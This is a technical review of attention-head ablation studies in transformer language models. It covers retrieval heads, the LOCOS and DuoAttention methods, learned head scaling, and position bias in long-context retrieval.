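*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who tested BERT's 144 heads in 2019 and found that most contributed little. They used zero ablation, which removes a head's entire output. Mean ablation keeps the head's average output and removes only what varies with the input, according to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025). Researchers can also leave a head running but hide some of the context from it.

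Suppose a head gives 50 percent of its attention weight to distant evidence, 20 percent to nearby tokens and 30 percent to a sink that adds nothing. It adds 5 points to the logit of the right answer, 4 from the evidence and 1 from the nearby tokens. Over many other prompts, it adds an average of 1.5 points to the same logit.

| Intervention | Points the head still adds |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 |
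| Mean ablation | 1.5 |
| Hiding the distant text | 2 |

The last figure is 2 rather than 1 because the remaining attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1, which doubles the weight on the nearby tokens. A head that cannot attend to distant text therefore still produces output, all of it from nearby text.

Researchers use these labels loosely. Some "mean ablations" replace only the head's query with an average, and others make the head attend equally to every token. In both cases the head still copies something into the residual stream. For this reason, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, removes the head's output as a stricter test of what the head contributes.

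The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems lowered performance by 41 percent with zero ablation and 36 percent with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between samples of problems. Disabling five random heads lowered performance by 6 percent.

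### Random heads as a control

Removing any part of a model can make it worse, so researchers usually also disable the same number of random heads for comparison, preferably in the same layers. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), disabling 128 selected heads in a Qwen model left it 10.9 percent accurate at retrieving the *k*-th record from its input, while disabling 128 random heads left it 98.1 percent accurate. In a Gemma model with eight heads disabled, the figures were 44.7 and 87.9 percent. The random-head figures are averages over three sets of heads.

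A single random set of heads may be unrepresentative, and its heads may be less active than the selected ones. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) controls for activity in Mamba-2, a state-space model that also has units called heads. Removing the heads that respond specially to the first token destroyed retrieval. Removing equally active heads from the same layers left the success rate at 100 percent with 1,024 tokens and 97 percent with 2,048, so high activity alone does not explain the damage.

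Accuracy can also be misleading because, as Huang notes, it cannot show further damage once it reaches its floor. Two sets of heads can then look equally important even if the model depends much more on one of them.

### The discovery of retrieval heads

The term "retrieval head" comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. (The lead author is Wenhao Wu, not the Xinyi Wu who analysed position bias mathematically.) They gave models needle tests and recorded where each head attended as the model wrote its answer. A head copies a token if it gives its highest attention weight to a token in the needle and the model then writes that same token. The score of a head is

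$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{number of needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}$$

Wenhao Wu and colleagues scored each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied 3 tokens of a 10-token needle scored 0.3. They averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

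In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, about 3 to 6 percent of heads passed this threshold, summarized in the abstract as less than 5 percent. Between 45 and 73 percent of heads never copied anything from the needle. Twelve heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B copied at least one token in every context, while weaker retrieval heads copied tokens only for certain content.

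Retrieval heads do not depend on long training texts. The original Llama-2-7B already had them with a 4,000-token context window. Its heads' retrieval scores correlated at 0.84 with those of a version trained further to handle 80,000 tokens. Such training mostly reuses the existing heads, although other training methods can strengthen them.

Masking retrieval heads provided causal evidence that retrieval depends on them. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, the long-context Llama-2-7B scored 63.6 on needle tests with its top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Scores fell below 50 when more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of all heads, were masked. The models first left out parts of the needle, for example recalling the sandwich but not the park, and then invented fluent answers, such as going to the beach.

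Masking random heads sometimes hurt performance too. With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral-7B solved 45.1 percent of school maths problems. This fell to 2.0 percent when 100 retrieval heads were masked and to 21.3 percent when 100 random heads were masked, so much of the damage came from losing about a tenth of the model's heads, whichever they were. On questions about recent news articles, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered the score by 23.1 points, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

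Models sometimes failed even with no heads masked. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the context, which are attention sinks. When it copied the wrong passage, they attended to that passage. If nearby text were taking attention weight from the correct passage within these heads, they should have attended to the most recent tokens instead. But Wenhao Wu's team describes these errors only through examples, and a local head in an earlier layer could still have distorted the query that the retrieval head used.

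### Heads that respond to the question

A head can help find a passage without copying its words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scores each head by the share of attention that the question's tokens give to the relevant passages. It calculates the scores from 70 questions about long chat histories.

Masking the 32 heads with the highest new scores in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3 percent of the total, made the model fail needle tests almost completely. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copying scores did much less damage, which is surprising because the copying scores came from needle tests and the new scores did not. Only eight heads were in both groups.

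The new method gave fairly stable results. Three separate sets of 128 questions produced lists of 64 heads that had at least 50 in common. But these heads overlapped little with the copying heads, so which heads count as "retrieval heads" depends largely on the test. Bayram also found that the number of retrieval heads in a model changes with the context length and the threshold.

The heads that retrieve also change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a random identifier in a long text and checked which heads copied each of its tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied each token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least one. The overlap between the sets of heads for consecutive tokens was 0.28 (shared heads divided by heads in either set), which means about six shared heads for two sets of 13.

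To test whether these changing heads matter, Yuping Lin and colleagues ran the model once for each token, masked the heads that had copied that token, and made the model generate it again. Accuracy collapsed at almost every length and depth. Masking a similar number of the usual retrieval heads, or of random heads, caused failures only at some lengths and depths. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the heads after seeing that they pointed to the token the model was about to write.

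As the researchers masked more of the heads that were copying a token, other heads, including about five to seven of the 20 strongest retrieval heads, began to copy it and partly compensated for the loss. Accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads. A modest effect from masking a fixed list of heads may therefore understate how much retrieval depends on heads that copy tokens.

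### Scoring what a head writes

All the methods above score heads by where they attend. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) scores them by how much they add to the answer's logit. The method, LOCOS, is meant for questions like those in NoLiMa, which share few words with the needle. If the needle connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Yuki", one head might give "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but add nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another might give it a weight of only 0.08 and add 1.3 to that logit.

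For each token *j* in the context, LOCOS calculates how much the head's reading of that token adds to the logit of the right answer:

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(u\cdot W v_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the token's value vector, *W* is the matrix that maps the value vector to the head's output, and *u* is the direction in the residual stream that raises the right answer's logit. The head's score is the total for the needle minus the total for the rest of the context, with the second total scaled down to the needle's length.

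Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the top heads with averages and tested the models on 800 other questions, in contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the right answer. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| How the researchers chose the heads | Qwen3-8B score with 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same calculation with attention weights only | 0.148 |
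| Copying score from ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Copying score from NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| At random | Between 0.358 and 0.402 |

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so disabling them would lower that logit even if they retrieved nothing. To control for this, Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that raised the same logit mainly by reading text outside the needle, which hardly changed the scores. Disabling the LOCOS heads also left the models' arithmetic and recall of facts, such as which country Paris is in, close to normal.

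The effect carried over to other tasks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55 to 8 percent on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 62 to 20 percent on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story.

Other methods sometimes identified more important heads than LOCOS did. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention weight alone reduced the NoLiMa score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by LOCOS. On MuSiQue, the heads with high copying scores mattered more than those chosen by LOCOS in three of the six models. Like any measure of direct contributions, LOCOS can miss heads that pass the evidence to later layers. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by a more direct causal test, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the LOCOS top ten.

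The LOCOS ranking also cannot identify heads that counteract the evidence. Suppose a context has a 20-token needle and 3,000 other tokens, and a head that reads only nearby text outside the needle lowers the right answer's logit by 3 points. LOCOS scales those 3 points down by 20/3,000, so the head scores 0.02. This score places it between the top heads and the lowest-scoring ones, which raise the right answer's logit by reading text outside the needle. Heads that counteract the evidence may exist, since disabling heads with high copying scores slightly raised BABILong accuracy in three models. This is one of several cases in which removing heads improves retrieval.

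### Hiding the middle from streaming heads

A model has to store the keys and values of every token its heads may read, which takes a lot of memory in a long context. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to save that memory by finding streaming heads, whose output barely changes when they can see only the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

They gave each head a gate *α* between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of its output:

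$$\text{output}=\alpha\cdot\text{full}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{streaming}$$

The full version of the head can read the whole context, while the streaming version can read only the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. All gates start at 1, and they are the only part of the model that training changes. Training penalises both high gates and any change in the model's final vectors. A gate therefore stays high only if restricting its head would change those vectors enough to outweigh the penalty on high gates.

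Xiao and colleagues trained the gates on books in which they had hidden ten random 32-word passkeys, and only the passkey tokens counted toward the loss. Ordinary text would have been less useful because models can predict most of it from nearby words. After 2,000 training steps, the researchers let the heads with the highest gate values keep the full context and restricted the rest.

In a version of Llama-2-7B, 25 percent of heads kept full access to the context, and in a version of Llama-3-8B, 50 percent did. Both models did about as well as the originals on needle-in-a-haystack tests at every depth, and the Llama-3-8B version did so with up to about a million tokens. In a separate passkey test on Llama-2-7B, hiding the middle tokens from streaming heads barely changed accuracy, while hiding them from retrieval heads severely reduced it. In Mistral-7B, giving streaming heads more than the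 first 16 and latest 64 tokens brought almost no improvement.

The proportions of 25 and 50 percent are much larger than Wenhao Wu's 3 to 6 percent, partly because the gates respond to any useful reading of distant text, not just copying. In Llama-3-8B, four heads also share each set of keys and values, so all four keep full access if any one of them needs it. Xiao and colleagues chose the cut-off themselves, so their percentages are not counts of the retrieval heads in each model.

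The experiment shows that models can retrieve a passkey when their streaming heads cannot attend to distant text. It does not test whether the output of those heads interferes with retrieval, because a restricted head still attends to nearby text and writes to the residual stream at full strength. If its output already made a wrong answer score higher than the correct one, blocking its attention to the middle of the context would not change that.

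The training method would also miss any benefit from reducing interference. It trains the gates to reproduce the original model's output, including its mistakes, so it would penalize a restriction that corrected an error. The method doesn't change competition within the retrieval heads either, because those heads keep their full context and any preference for nearby tokens.

### Recall of random words

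Two 2026 studies from the Indiana University group that had measured recency in small GPT-2 models examine position and ablation together. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models. Each prompt contained five short "episodes" separated by 200 random tokens. An episode consisted of a unique cue, a token shared by all five episodes, and a unique target. The prompt ended with one cue and the shared token, and the researchers measured the probability of the matching target, averaged over 500 shuffles of the random tokens.

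In the abstract, Bajaj and colleagues report that retrieval was reliably weakest for episodes in the middle, in line with the lost-in-the-middle effect. Their detailed results mostly show a recency effect instead. In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma, the right target was generally most probable when its episode was near the end. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba retrieved less reliably when the episode was near the end. The study is therefore stronger evidence that position affects retrieval independently of meaning than that the middle is always the worst position.

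The researchers also disabled up to 100 induction heads in each transformer. Probability then spread from the right target to the targets of other episodes, so these heads help a model tell similar passages apart. Disabling random heads usually had less effect, but disabling 50 or 100 of them sometimes caused a large disruption. In a related test, the input repeated one token many times, each time followed by a different word, and the researchers measured the average probability of those words. Disabling induction heads lowered this average more than disabling random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons.

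A follow-up, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, April 2026), used a simpler prompt that listed 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. A model that recalls the list in order should next produce the word that followed that word in the list. The table shows the probability, in percent, that the instruction-trained versions of four models gave this next word. Disabling one random head changes little, so the first column approximates the intact model.

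| Model | 1 random head disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.4 |

Disabling induction heads weakened ordered recall in the three models that had shown it clearly. Disabling 100 random heads strengthened it in these four models and in three of the four base versions. The exception was the base version of Gemma, where the probability fell from 7.1 to 0.5 percent. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads normally oppose or dilute ordered recall. That would be competition between heads, but nobody checked whether the heads responsible were local.

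A higher probability in this test does not necessarily mean better retrieval, because the prompt contains no request for the next word. The researchers therefore also gave Llama and Qwen examples of letter lists followed by exact copies, then a new list to copy. With all heads active, the instruction-trained Qwen chose the right next letter 97 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 100 percent with 50 random heads disabled and fell to zero with 50 induction heads disabled. With 100 heads disabled, the comparison no longer showed that induction heads mattered more, since accuracy was 25 percent without the induction heads and zero without the random ones.

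The induction scores may be inflated. They are supposed to measure the share of a head's attention that goes to the token after the earlier match. In the base version of Mistral-7B they averaged 0.54 across heads, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, so a typical head would be giving more than half its weight to one token. That is hard to reconcile with Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, in which sinks took 60 percent of the weight, although the census used novels rather than repeated word lists. If the scores are inflated, the labels may not separate induction heads from other heads as clearly as they seem to.

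Disabling heads of either kind commonly increased recency: words near the end of the list became more probable. This suggests that recency did not come mainly from the disabled heads. It could still come from local heads, because the random heads probably included both local heads and heads that attend to distant text, and 100 heads are only a tenth of Llama's total, so most of its local heads would have remained. Bajaj and colleagues leave open which properties of a head produce recency. Repeating the experiment with heads grouped by how far back they attend would help answer this.

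## Experiments that weaken heads to see whether some hold distant content back

If some heads hold distant content back, weakening them should help a model retrieve that content. Bajaj and colleagues found a hint of this when disabling random heads strengthened ordered recall. Other researchers have searched directly for harmful heads and found some, but nobody has yet established that these are the local heads.

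### Removing heads one at a time

Lee and colleagues used a line-retrieval test to search for harmful heads in LongChat-7B. The model reads a long list in which each line pairs a random name, such as "verdant-efficiency", with a number of up to five digits, and then must give the number for one name. The model accepts inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 98 percent at 9,000 tokens to 32 percent at 31,000.

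The researchers removed one head at a time and compared the model's accuracy with and without it. Some removals lowered accuracy and others raised it. The largest changes in either direction were about 20 percentage points or more. A head that helped or hurt accuracy at a medium length generally did the same at a long one.

They then adjusted many heads at once. Cutting the output of the heads whose removal had helped at both lengths by 10 percent raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32 to 56 percent. The same cut to the heads whose removal had hurt at both lengths lowered accuracy substantially. Weakening the first group and strengthening the second, each by 10 percent, worked better than only weakening the first.

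The most harmful head, L1H18, is in the model's second layer. Its output consists of 128 numbers, called channels. Removing channel 94 alone raised accuracy by 12 points, which was most of the gain from removing the whole head, while removing some other channels lowered accuracy. A single head can therefore both help and hurt accuracy. Removing an output channel doesn't change the head's own attention weights, so the gain came from changing the head's output rather than which tokens it attends to.

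The gain from the combined cut is probably inflated. The scores are all multiples of 2 percentage points, which suggests 50 questions per length, so a rise from 32 to 56 percent would mean 12 more correct answers. Lee and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on line retrieval and then tested the cut on the same task. Among 1,024 heads, some will look harmful by chance, and if the test used the same questions, the measured gain would include that chance effect.

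### Why a small cut can change many answers

Suppose retrieval heads add 3.0 to the logit of the right digit and other heads add 3.2 to the logit of a wrong one, so the model writes the wrong digit. Scaling the other heads by 0.9 reduces their contribution to 2.88. The right digit's logit is then 0.12 higher, so the model writes the right digit.

A cut of this size changes the answer only when the two digits' scores are close. If the right digit has 3.0 points, the cut corrects the error only when the wrong digit has less than 3.33. Also strengthening the retrieval heads by a tenth raises that limit to 3.67, which may be why the combined adjustment did better. If the other heads add 4.0 points to the wrong digit's score, neither adjustment is enough.

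Small improvements in per-digit accuracy also compound, because every digit has to be right for the whole number to be right. If a model gets each of five digits right 80 percent of the time, independently, it gets the whole number right 33 percent of the time. At 89 percent per digit, that rises to 56 percent. Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, since scaling a head also changes the input to later layers.

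### Learned scales

Testing heads by hand is slow, so SEAL learns a scale for each head, 1,024 in all for LongChat-7B. It trains only these scales, using 50 generated examples that match the test's format but have random content. A finer version learns one scale per channel. The table shows line-retrieval accuracy in percent.

| Model | Input length in tokens | Unmodified | Scale per head | Scale per channel |
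|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 9,000 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| LongChat-7B | 19,000 | 84 | 98 | 94 |
| LongChat-7B | 31,000 | 32 | 80 | 88 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16,000 | 42 | 94 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 31,000 | 94 | 100 | 98 |

These gains are better evidence than the hand-made cut because the training examples had different content from the test, but they are still specific to the format. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised LongChat-7B's accuracy from 54 to 84 percent at 23,000 tokens and from 32 to 50 percent at the longest length, so some of the original failures could be fixed without changing the model.

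The adjustments barely lowered LongChat-7B's score on the MMLU exam, from 42.5 before training to 42.3 with head scales and 42.2 with channel scales. But MMLU questions are usually short, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the model can do without the weakened heads in a long text.

Lee and colleagues also checked how the scales corrected LongChat-7B when it wrote 24856 instead of 24819. The head scales lowered the logit of the wrong digit, 5, and raised that of the right digit, 1. With channel scales, both the heads' direct contributions and the final logits strongly favoured the 1. This is a single example, and direct contributions are of little use for judging an early head such as L1H18, which has 30 layers after it.

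### Why the harmful heads need not be local

Nobody measured how far back SEAL's harmful heads attend. A head that copies from the wrong line would cause errors whether that line was 50 or 15,000 tokens away. In a list with hundreds of similar lines, such heads are at least as plausible a cause of errors as heads that read only nearby text.

Scales learned for finding the most common words in a list also helped with a similar word-frequency task, and vice versa. Neither set transferred well to following a value through a chain of variables. If one group of local heads held distant content back in general, weakening it should have helped with all three tasks.

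Most of SEAL's results concern input length. Lee and colleagues report line retrieval at several lengths, but they place the target line at random in the list, so those scores cannot show a dip in the middle. They also ran a needle test at different depths, where scores improved markedly, but they show the results only as coloured grids and do not analyse the middle separately. The adjustments may have corrected a problem that grows with length at every depth.

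Wenhao Wu and colleagues found that removing random heads hardly changed needle scores, so ordinary heads do not seem to do much harm in simple retrieval. But those scores were already high, which left little room for improvement.

### Suppression heads tested by position

Tan, Qian and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the effect of the answer's depth in the context in *PEAR*. They selected heads on one task, weakened them, and tested the model on another task with the answer at five positions.

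To select heads, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, so that it could predict each token in the second sequence by copying from the first. At the position that predicts the last token, they replaced one head's output with its average. If the correct token's logit rose, the head had been suppressing copying. They kept the 30 strongest suppressors in Llama-2-7B, 22 in OPT-6.7B and 21 in Baichuan-13B, and used 500 more random sequences to learn a scaling factor for each head's output. Most of the factors were below 1.

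The test used the 2,655 questions from the original lost-in-the-middle experiments, with ten documents each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Heads | Answer in 1st document | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 64.1 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 62.7 | 67.5 |
| | Rescaled | 62.7 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 69.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | Original | 19.1 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 22.6 |
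| | Rescaled | 20.2 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 22.9 |
| Baichuan-13B | Original | 12.3 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| | Rescaled | 14.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 13.9 |

Llama's largest gains were in the middle, at the fifth and seventh documents. But Llama had almost no dip to begin with, since its average over the three middle positions was only 1.3 points below its average over the two ends. OPT had the only clear dip, which was 4.5 points before rescaling and 4.2 after.

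The pattern in Llama also does not fit heads that favour nearby text. Weakening the heads lowered accuracy for the first document by 1.4 points and raised it for the last by 2.0, although the first document is farthest from the question and should have gained most. In the other two models, the last document gained least, as the suppression claim predicts, but the differences between positions were only about a point.

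The selection task had little to do with distance. For Llama, the random sequence was at most 50 tokens long, so the model never had to copy from more than about 50 tokens back. A head that suppresses copying at that range may suppress it at any range. Tan and colleagues do not claim that their suppressors work in the same way. They also report no test with random heads, and learned scales on 30 random heads might have helped too.

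### Brakes and compensation

Some suppressors may prevent overconfident predictions. Tan and colleagues point to a well-studied head in GPT-2 Small that hinders copying an answer from the context, which earlier researchers interpreted this way. Hindering copying can only do harm on a repeated random sequence, where the copied token is always right, but it might stop the model from copying a wrong answer when a set of documents contains several plausible ones.

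Heads that act as brakes also make pruning results harder to interpret. Suppose a harmful head adds 1.0 point to a wrong answer's score, and a later head responds by subtracting 0.6. Removing the harmful head also removes the later head's response, so the wrong answer's score falls by only 0.4. Pruning therefore understates the harmful head's direct effect by more than half. Removing the later head instead raises the wrong answer's score by 0.6, which makes that head look helpful, but it would look harmful in a context where the same answer was right.

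Scaling a head by 0.9 disturbs the model less than removing it, but later heads' outputs can still change in response. Researchers can measure this by recording every later head's contribution before and after the scaling. They can also isolate the scaling's direct effect by holding the later heads' outputs at their original values.

### A head that favours the latest value

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) set up a task in which favoring recent text works against finding the right answer. Each prompt assigned three values in turn to one key, with filler between them, and the model had to give the first value. The filler repeated a competing value 12 times.

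In the small model Gemma-2-2B, they found one head that works against the right value and one that supports it. Disabling the first, L25H2, raised the right value's logit by 0.51 points relative to its competitor, averaged over 159 prompts. Disabling the second, L22H3, which they call an "anti-recency" head, lowered it by 0.32. L25H2 is in the last layer, so it cannot do harm by changing the input to a later attention head. It must act on the answer directly or through the feed-forward network that follows it.

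Karim and colleagues chose these heads by their effect and did not measure how locally they attend. The competing value was frequent as well as recent, so L25H2 may respond to repetition. Their tests of whole layers suggest that late feed-forward networks also contribute to the competition, so weakening heads might not remove all of it.

In a related task with two keys, the right value often reached the final position without determining the answer. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong value with 256 filler tokens in each gap, a simple classifier could still read the right value from the final residual stream 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by guessing. With 512 filler tokens, it could do so 39 percent of the time. A classifier can detect information that the model cannot use, but the result is consistent with competing signals outweighing the right value after it reaches the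 final position.

Experiments on memory for letters support the same view. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) compared two remedies for interference from distractor letters. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads barely helped. Removing information about which letters were distractors, whichever head had written it, cut the false alarm rate from 20–30 percent to about 10 percent and hardly changed the rate of correct detections. Competition inside those three heads was therefore a minor part of the problem. The distractors could have been near or far, so this experiment also doesn't settle the role of local heads.

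### Disabling heads that are local by design

Researchers can choose heads by locality in ALiBi models because each head has a fixed distance penalty. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) trained ALiBi models with 148 million parameters, 30 layers and nine heads per layer on contexts of 2,048 tokens. The first head in each layer has the steepest penalty, and beyond about 124 tokens its attention weights are typically so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

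The researchers disabled the same numbered head in every layer, so each comparison removed 30 heads. The retrieval scores below summarise accuracy over distances within the training length, with a maximum of 1. The last column averages scores on three language benchmarks.

| Head disabled in every layer | Passkey | One needle | Several needles | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 53.9 |
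| Most local | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.8 |
| Fifth of nine | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 51.1 |
| Second least local | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.7 |
| Least local | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 51.3 |

Removing the most local heads destroyed retrieval, while removing the same number of middle heads from the same layers barely affected it. These models need their local heads to retrieve. But language scores also fell most without the local heads, so the models may have failed at retrieval because they could no longer process text properly. Removing heads completely also doesn't show whether only weakening them would have helped.

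Dawes and colleagues offer another possible reason for such damage. In their models, the recency that local layers add to the residual stream builds up smoothly from layer to layer, and the buildup is similar at two model sizes. They take this as a sign that this recency serves a function, though they could not fully isolate its causal role.

Schröder and colleagues also trained models without steep penalties. These models scored higher than the standard design on the passkey test (0.98 versus 0.80) but lower on the single-needle test (0.46 versus 0.65). The passkey prompts repeat the same filler sentences and state the passkey twice, while the needle appears once in a real document. Models might therefore need local heads for ordinary text but not for simple filler.

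That comparison changed more than the local heads. In each layer of the standard design, five of the nine heads have steeper penalties and three have flatter penalties than any head in the altered models. The altered models therefore lacked the heads best suited to distant text, which could explain their lower needle scores. The passkey gain is also uncertain, because the standard models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 across training runs.

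### An experiment that would decide the matter

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have selected heads by a measured recency score, weakened them and reported accuracy by depth. The position-term test in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* reduced recency directly, but in heads chosen for their function. Schröder and colleagues chose heads by locality, but disabled them completely and measured accuracy by distance rather than by depth in a context of fixed length.

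The missing experiment requires an open model whose accuracy clearly dips when the evidence is in the middle of the input. For example, the model might answer 70 percent of questions correctly with the evidence at the start, 55 percent with it in the middle and 72 percent with it at the end. As in the original document test, only the position of the evidence should change.

Researchers could exclude attention sinks and then rank heads by the share of their attention weight that falls within a recent window, a score that Ghaddar and colleagues used. They should measure this share at the question and answer tokens, because a head's locality can change with the task. They should leave any head that also scores highly for retrieval out of the local group.

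Most of the controls can come from other ablation studies. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* used separate inputs to choose and test heads, and random control sets matched by layer. For experiments that weaken local heads, the control heads should also match them in output size, since cutting a large output by a tenth removes more than cutting a small one by a tenth.

Each head's output should be reduced gradually, for example to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of its original value. One version of the experiment should apply the reduction to every token, and another only to the tokens of the question and answer. In the second version, the local heads can still join word pieces and mark word order while the model reads the documents. If only the second version improves retrieval, local heads help encode the evidence but interfere when the model uses it.

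Weakening known retrieval heads would check that the test can detect an effect, because accuracy should then fall at every depth. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found this pattern after masking such heads in models that process both images and text. Heads identified at 8,000 tokens still mattered at 100,000 or more, so identifying heads at one length may be enough.

If local heads cause part of the loss in the middle, weakening them should shrink the dip, measured as the average accuracy at the two ends of the context minus accuracy in the middle. The invented figures below would support that claim.

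| Heads weakened | Start | Middle | End | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 55 | 72 | 16 |
| Matched random heads | 69 | 56 | 71 | 14 |
| Local heads | 70 | 64 | 70 | 6 |

The dip is 8 points smaller with the local heads weakened than with the random ones. With 2,655 questions at each position, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 points if all the answers were independent, and probably less because the questions are the same. An 8-point difference would therefore be clear. In a model like Llama-2-7B, whose dip was only 1.3 points in Tan and colleagues' test, there would be almost nothing to detect.

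Scaling head outputs would not detect a preference for nearby text within the retrieval heads themselves. Researchers could test for this by leaving all outputs at full strength and subtracting 1 or 2 from those heads' attention scores for the nearest 100 tokens that do not contain the evidence. The control would subtract the same amount from the scores for 100 tokens elsewhere with similar attention weight. If lowering the scores for nearby tokens shrinks the dip but weakening the local heads does not, the cause is recency bias in the retrieval heads rather than the separate local heads.

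## Changes to attention that restore the middle

Researchers can change which positions a head attends to instead of scaling its output. If removing a model's preference for certain positions helps it use the middle of its context, that preference was part of the problem. Most researchers who made such changes wanted to improve the model rather than explain the effect, so their experiments often lack the comparisons needed to explain it.

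### Subtracting the effect of position

Two repairs from 2024 addressed the lost-in-the-middle effect directly, mostly in models released in 2023. One of them, *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024), started from Vicuna-7B's errors on the 20-document task. When the right document was tenth and the model answered wrongly, its answer tended to resemble the first document, even after the researchers shuffled the documents. Attention, averaged over all heads and layers, was U-shaped across document positions. In 74 percent of 712 errors, the answer most resembled a document in the half that received more attention.

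This link is only a correlation, so the researchers tried to separate the effect of position from that of content. They assumed that the attention a document *d* receives at position *k* is a simple sum, apart from noise:

$$\text{attention}(d,k)=\text{relevance}(d)+\text{bias}(k)$$

One way to measure a model's positional attention bias is to place the same dummy document at each position in turn and record how much attention it receives. Subtracting that amount from the attention a real document receives at the same position cancels the bias. Suppose the first document receives 9 units and the tenth receives 5, while the dummy receives 8 and 2 in those positions. Subtraction leaves the first document with 1 unit and the tenth with 3, so the tenth now ranks higher.

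The sum is a fair approximation, since the difference in attention between two documents at one position had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their difference at another. When the right document was in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three by raw attention 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent by chance and 68.3 percent by calibrated attention. The model's attention therefore reflected the middle document's relevance, but the effect of position hid it.

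Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed each head's attention among the documents according to the calibrated values, keeping the total the same. They did this in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. The table gives percent accuracy with 20 documents for Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B on SynthWiki, a set of questions about invented people, and on the Google questions from the original experiments. The dip is the average accuracy at the two ends minus the accuracy in the middle.

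| Model and questions | Attention | 1st | 10th | 20th | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google | Original | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 14.0 |
| | Calibrated | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 2.9 |
| Tulu, Google | Original | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 | 16.4 |
| | Calibrated | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 16.3 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | Original | 53.7 | 43.6 | 60.2 | 13.3 |
| | Calibrated | 57.8 | 51.2 | 68.8 | 12.1 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | Original | 80.4 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 27.8 |
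| | Calibrated | 82.2 | 75.2 | 96.1 | 14.0 |

Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points in all four cases, but the dip shrank substantially in only two. For Tulu on the Google questions, accuracy rose 15 points at the end and 8 in the middle, so the dip stayed as deep.

Calibration probably produces gains at the end because it sharpens attention as well as removing position bias. The bias favoured the end, so removing it alone would not be expected to help there. With the researchers' settings, a document whose calibrated attention is higher by 0.0001 per token receives about 7.4 times as much weight. Evenly spread attention in a 3,000-token context would be 0.00033 per token, so a small difference in estimated relevance becomes a large difference in weight, which can help wherever the right document is.

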